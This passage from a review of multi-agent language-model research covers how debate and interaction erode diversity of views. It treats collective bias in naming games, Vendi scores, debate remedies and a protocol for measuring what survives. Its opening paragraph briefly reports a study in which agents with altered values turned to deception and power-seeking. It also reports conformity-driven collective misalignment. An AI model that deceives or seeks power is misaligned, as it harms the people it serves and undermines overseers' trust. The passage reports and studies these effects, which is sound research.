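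Communities can also develop new behavior that has little to do with variety. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a simulated economy where they had to work in shared factories to survive. When the researchers removed benevolence from every agent's values, the population quickly collapsed. When they removed it from only some agents, survival changed abruptly at a share of about 25%. Changing the agents' values also led to deception and power-seeking. These outcomes are emergent, but they don't measure how widely the agents' values differ.

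### A new preference that all agents share

A population can develop a preference that its members do not show when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention a larger population. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models.

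Populations settled on a single letter, as expected when agents earn points for matching. Llama-3.1-70B agents with no history, choosing between Q and M, picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Surprisingly, their populations still settled on M more often than on Q.

The bias appeared as agents gained experience. After one interaction, an agent almost always repeated its letter if it had matched and switched if it had not. This behavior favored neither letter, and overall choices remained close to even. By the third interaction, the model favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, the probability of choosing M rose to 56%. Agents then met M more often, which increased its lead.

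The preference was therefore new in the sense that testing an agent without a history would have missed it. But the model already responded to particular histories in a biased way, and interaction supplied those histories. Interaction also removed variety. In one population, the agents' first choices were almost evenly divided, with an entropy near 1 bit, but all the agents ended up using the same letter, which reduced the entropy to 0.

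Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may be repeating what they learned from research on such games. They showed the prompt to 14 models, most of which identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models treated the game as having only two players. If every agent kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree.

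The objection is a good reason not to treat the agents' convergence as evidence about human societies. It is much weaker against the collective bias, because knowing the rules of a coordination game gives an agent no reason to prefer M to Q, and because the preferred letter differed between models.

The same effect occurs with socially meaningful words. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations using choice probabilities taken from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Interaction sometimes created a preference, sometimes amplified one that single agents already had, and sometimes reversed it. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favored "gay".

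Larger populations also produced less variety between runs. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 100% as the population grew, so the entropy of outcomes across runs fell from 0.95 bits to 0. Newer models may show the same effect. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly stronger as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents.

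## Which designs keep the agents' differences in the output?

No design tested so far keeps all of the agents' differences through a discussion. The safest approach is to save each agent's answer before it sees the others' answers, and to report those saved answers next to the final result. Interventions during a debate mostly slow the loss of differences. Designers can intervene when choosing the agents, deciding which agents see which answers, presenting peers' views, and reporting the result.

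### Who is in the group

Mixing backbones adds some variety, and the roles and ranks within a group can also matter. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine learning topics. Most groups ran on DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024. For each design, they ran 50 separate sessions per topic, and each session ended with one proposal.

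They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set of texts. A program computes how similar in meaning every pair of texts is, from 1 for identical texts to 0 for unrelated ones. If $K$ is the table of similarities among $n$ texts and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

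The eigenvalues add up to 1 and show how evenly the texts spread over independent directions of meaning. The score ranges from 1 for $n$ identical texts to $n$ for $n$ unrelated texts. Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and count as 1.75 ideas.

If any two answers are either identical or unrelated, the Vendi score equals $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers in bits. For example, five agents split 2–2–1 on Ukraine's admission have an entropy of 1.52 bits and so hold 2.87 effective answers. Unlike entropy, the score is lower when different answers are similar. If "admission after reforms" is half similar to both "favor" and "oppose", the same split scores only 2.38. When five doctoral students compared pairs of proposal sets, the Vendi score agreed with their majority judgment in 87% of cases.

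| Group | Agents' roles | Vendi score over all topics |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | First-year doctoral students, no leader | 8.08 |
| Leader-led | A senior expert directing junior colleagues | 6.93 |
| Vertical | Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 |
| Naive | Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 |
| Interdisciplinary | Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

The experts from different fields produced the least variety, although a designer looking for variety would probably choose them. On neuroscience, they repeatedly proposed multi-scale models of synaptic plasticity with clinical uses. The groups of students proposed work on subjects including memory replay, attention and alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks.

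These scores pool all 20 topics, so they include differences between topics such as robotics and neuroscience. Within a single topic, the horizontal groups averaged 2.76 and the interdisciplinary groups 2.20, which is 25% higher for the horizontal groups, compared with 74% higher in the pooled scores. The leader-led groups, which rank second in the pooled scores, averaged only 2.29 within a topic.

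Calling the agents "junior" does not explain the advantage. When Chen and colleagues had agents of the same rank talk as equals, senior personas scored slightly higher than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89 within a topic). They conclude that expertise narrows the results only when the group also has a hierarchy or divided roles. In groups with a leader, the other agents' messages stayed much closer in meaning to the leader's opening message than students' messages did to the first student's.

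The extra variety did not clearly lower quality. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave the interdisciplinary proposals 8.50 out of 10 overall and the students' proposals 7.88, but rated the students' proposals as more workable (7.95 against 6.42). Only the diversity scores were checked against human judgment.

Adding agents helped little. As groups grew from three to seven agents, the average score within a topic rose only 7%, from 3.09 to 3.32, while the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Most of that fall comes from dividing by a larger number, since the score per agent would have been 0.44 if the four extra agents had contributed nothing. The score counts distinct ideas among 50 final proposals, one per session, so a larger group does not add proposals to the pool.

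### Who reads whom

In blind writing, every agent writes a first contribution before reading anyone else's, and then discussion starts. The procedure comes from the nominal group technique, a method for running human meetings. In Chen and colleagues' sessions, discussions started out much more varied with blind writing than with the standard format.

Separate subgroups helped later in the discussion. In each round, the program divided the agents into new random subgroups, and agents read only what members of their own subgroups had written. Diversity rebounded midway through these sessions, and the agents' messages in the second half contained the most substantial criticism. A leader then wrote the result from the most recent rounds, so a view that agents voiced only at the start could be left out despite the subgroups.

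Blind writing did not reliably make the final proposals more varied. The researchers compared it with an open format in which agents spoke in turn and could read the whole conversation. With DeepSeek-V3 and senior personas, variety within a topic scored 3.13 in the open format and 2.67 with blind writing. With junior personas, the two scores were almost equal. GPT-5.1 scored 2.82 in the open format, 2.53 with blind writing and 1.66 in the standard format. For DeepSeek-V3, it is unclear whether blind writing beat the standard format, because one appendix gives the standard score as 3.09 and another implies about 1.66.

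The benefit of having agents write without seeing each other's answers is clearest in the first round, and a system that discards those first answers after the discussion may lose that benefit. Fadel and colleagues would therefore treat answers from later rounds as arguments instead of votes.

Variety within one session is also a poor guide to variety across sessions. Ideas became more varied over the rounds of a discussion even as the group settled on a direction, because agents developed different details of a shared plan. The final proposals from separate sessions could still be very similar. For example, 50 groups could each discuss several ways of modeling synaptic plasticity and still produce proposals that repeat the same idea.

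These results concern the variety of ideas, so they may not carry over to the values of agents that represent people. Five proposals can differ completely in method and still rest on the same view of what research is for. Any new idea adds to the variety of a set of proposals, but a new opinion does not make up for losing one that a represented group holds. The Vendi score may also miss disagreements about values. Essays for and against Ukraine's admission discuss the same institutions and risks, so a program that compares meanings may rate them as similar.

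A program can also learn to choose which peers each agent reads. The one in *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round, then chooses what each agent will read next and adjusts how randomly each agent writes. The researchers tested it on mathematics and question answering, with models including Qwen3-8B. The program learns from a reward for correct final answers, which isn't available for questions of value. A designer could reward it for preserving minority views instead, but it might then learn to keep agents from reading anyone who disagrees with them.

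### How agents see their peers' views

Hiding who wrote each answer makes agents defer less to their peers, at least on questions with correct answers. A standard debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the others as its peers'. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels in groups of five small or mid-sized open models from 2023 to 2025, where each agent read one peer's answer.

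The effect was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. With labels, an agent that disagreed with its peer adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Removing the labels reduced switches from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, and switches from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one by 14.9%. On a medical test, the benefit of fewer harmful switches outweighs the loss of some useful corrections.

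Less deference does not necessarily mean more diversity, however. If two agents that disagree read each other's answers and independently decide whether to switch, at the rates above, they end up agreeing only when exactly one of them switches. That happens 31% of the time with labels and 50% without, because with labels both agents usually switch and trade answers. The calculation is rough, since the agents may not decide independently, but it shows why a study of anonymity should measure the spread of the group's answers as well as each agent's rate of switching.

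### Three remedies for a long debate

Groups of 25 small-model agents had lost most of their variance in ten-round debates. Fadel and colleagues tested remedies on contested questions using the same debate setup. Each remedy changes only the prompts and the rules for accepting a reply.

*Private Anchor* separates what an agent writes for itself from what it tells the group. The agent first writes a private reply, and from the third round on it writes two, so that the program can check whether they agree. The program then sets a self-trust value $\alpha$ between 0.75 and 0.95. The value is higher when the private replies are consistent and confident. It goes to the maximum when at least two neighbors, and at least a quarter of them, have just moved the same way and at least one seems to be following the group. Next, the program combines the agent's private position $y$ with its neighbors'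 average public position $\bar{q}$:

$$A=\alpha y+(1-\alpha)\bar{q}$$

For an agent at +0.67 whose neighbors average −0.5, this anchor is +0.61 at the highest self-trust and +0.38 at the lowest. The agent never sees the anchor. A judge model compares the anchor with the agent's next private reply and decides whether the agent moved for a stated reason or followed the group. If the agent followed the group, the program leaves that move out of the anchor. Finally, the agent writes its public reply under a prompt that gives its self-trust as a percentage and tells it to rely on its own view.

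*Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate* changes how arguments reach an agent. The program removes names, merges near-duplicate texts, groups the rest by side and adds a note that the number of arguments for a side is not a reason to favor it. If a side has shrunk to 30% of the agents or less, the program shows its recent arguments again. The agent then answers twice, once with the arguments in favor first and once with those against first. It may change its position only if both answers move in the same direction, and then only by the smaller amount. For example, an agent at +0.67 whose two answers are 0 and +0.33 moves to +0.33. If one answer is 0 and the other is still +0.67, it stays at +0.67. After two rounds without a change, an agent that isn't neutral has to consider an argument for the opposite side and answer again.

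*Role-Grounding Reasoning* is much simpler. Before giving an opinion, the agent writes one sentence about an everyday concern of its role, such as a nurse's experience of how heat affects patients. It must then use that observation in its reasoning and may not cite agreement as a reason.

| Remedy | Runs with more variance than without it | Variance after ten rounds | Average round in which variance halved | Runs classed as unanimous or one-sided | Model calls per agent and round |
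|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.113 | 2.8 | 53 | 1 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 65 of 108 | 0.179 | 3.9 | 46 | 4–5 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 68 of 108 | 0.169 | 2.9 | 36 | 4–5 |
| Order-balanced debate | 84 of 108 | 0.226 | 4.0 | 5 | 2 or more |
| Role-grounding | 74 of 108 | 0.187 | 3.6 | 47 | 1 |

None of the three remedies prevented the loss of variance. They mostly delayed it by about one round. By the tenth round, variance had still halved in at least 84 of 108 runs with each remedy, compared with 105 without one. Such a short delay is useful only if the discussion ends soon afterwards.

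Order-balanced debate had the best results. Agents working alone also lost variance, ending at 0.324, and this remedy kept about half of the additional variance that discussion would otherwise have removed. It also nearly eliminated one-sided endings and left agents with more moderate opinions. But the researchers did not test the remedy on agents working alone. A rule that blocks changes of opinion probably also blocks some that agents would make without peers, so the gain may come partly from making agents less likely to change their opinions for any reason.

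Measurement is a further problem for two of the remedies because the model that scores the agents' positions also acts within the debate, as the judge in Private Anchor and as the gatekeeper in order-balanced debate. If it misreads a text and blocks a real change, the recorded variance stays high even though the agent's opinion has changed. A different scoring model, or people reading the final texts, could check how much of the gain is real. Role-grounding avoids this problem because scoring happens only after the agents have written.

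Instructions can also keep agents' public statements apart for a while after their private opinions have converged. This seems to have happened with Private Anchor, which told agents to lean on their own views. Variance in the public replies halved about a round later than without the instruction, but variance in the private replies halved almost as early as in untreated groups.

Role-grounding made agents sound more different. A simple classifier identified an agent's role from its final text 74% of the time, compared with 18% without role-grounding and 16% by chance. But runs in which roles became easier to recognize did not reliably keep more variance in opinion. A nurse and an accountant can give distinctive reasons for the same position, so a designer who reads a few messages to judge diversity of opinion may overestimate it.

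The remedies have not been tested on questions with correct answers, where they could block corrections. An agent with a wrong answer might find the right argument convincing only when it comes first, and the order-balanced rule would then block the correction. That remedy also removes names, and removing names prevented some useful corrections on Choi and colleagues' medical questions.

### How the system reports the result

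A designer can keep minority views in the output without changing the debate. The simplest method is to publish the agents' first answers beside the final decision, with the number of agents who gave each answer. Proportional voting and belief merging can also keep minority views in some cases.

Giving a minority view more weight than its share of the votes can reduce accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* examined debates among three agents from different companies on 1,754 questions with correct answers. The agents ended in a 2–1 split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Always following the majority discarded those 175 correct answers, but always following the dissenter would have lost more correct answers than it recovered.

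A language model that read the debates and decided when to overrule the majority lowered the system's accuracy. A small statistical classifier did better, using features such as whether the dissenter had held its position and introduced new arguments. When siding with the dissenter changed whether the system's answer was correct, it turned a wrong answer into a right one 81.2% of the time. But the classifier learned from questions with known answers, which disputes about values lack. A system can avoid this problem by following the majority and reporting the dissent, so that the reader still sees the other view.

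### A protocol for measuring what survives

To find where a system loses diversity, a researcher has to measure diversity at each stage and repeat the whole procedure. The protocol below combines Xu and colleagues' survey measures and same-persona noise test with Fadel and colleagues' solo control, and adds a measurement of the output.

1. Before the first run, fix the question, the possible answers, the people each agent represents and the diversity measure.
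2. Have every agent answer alone, and save the answers. Compare them with human data to check value alignment. Repeat this step with agents that all share one persona, to estimate how much of the diversity is random.
3. Continue from the same first answers in two ways. In the group run, agents read one another's answers. In the solo control, each agent reads only its own. Keep the number of rounds and all other instructions the same, including any remedy.
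4. At the end, record each agent's stated answer and ask for a private one. If a prompt has told agents to defend their views, remove that instruction before asking.
5. Produce the output, and have someone who has not seen the agents' answers list the positions in it. Produce a second output from the first answers for comparison.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new first answers. Report every run, and measure how much the outputs differ between runs.

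Applied to the earlier example of Ukraine's admission, with three rounds of discussion and a solo control added, one run might look like this:

| Measurement | Favor | After reforms | Oppose | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.52 bits |
| Solo control after three rounds | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.37 bits |
| Group after three rounds | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 bits |
| Majority vote | Adopted | – | – | 0 bits |
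| Published tally of first answers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.52 bits |

The agents would have lost 0.15 bits even without reading one another. The exchange removed another 0.65 bits, and the vote removed the remaining 0.72. A better debate format could preserve at most the 0.65 bits, and readers would see none of them unless the output also changed. The published tally loses nothing in this example, but it omits any good arguments from the discussion, so it works best alongside the final result.

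Suppose the vote in ten such runs favors admission seven times and admission after reforms three times. The outputs then have an entropy of 0.88 bits across runs, although each output contains only one position.

The controls roughly double the number of model calls in a run. A plain debate with five first answers, three further rounds and a written summary takes 21 calls. Adding the solo control, the private answers and a second summary brings this to 42, or 420 for ten runs. These totals don't include the same-persona agents or the human check of the outputs.

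Repeating runs is worthwhile because a few can easily mislead. If discussion had no effect and each group were equally likely to end above or below its solo control, three out of three groups would still end below it one time in eight, and five out of five one time in 32. Testing remedies takes more runs than these, because their effects are smaller and less consistent. In Fadel and colleagues' experiment, a remedy changed variance in the same direction in all three repetitions for only 14 to 23 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network.
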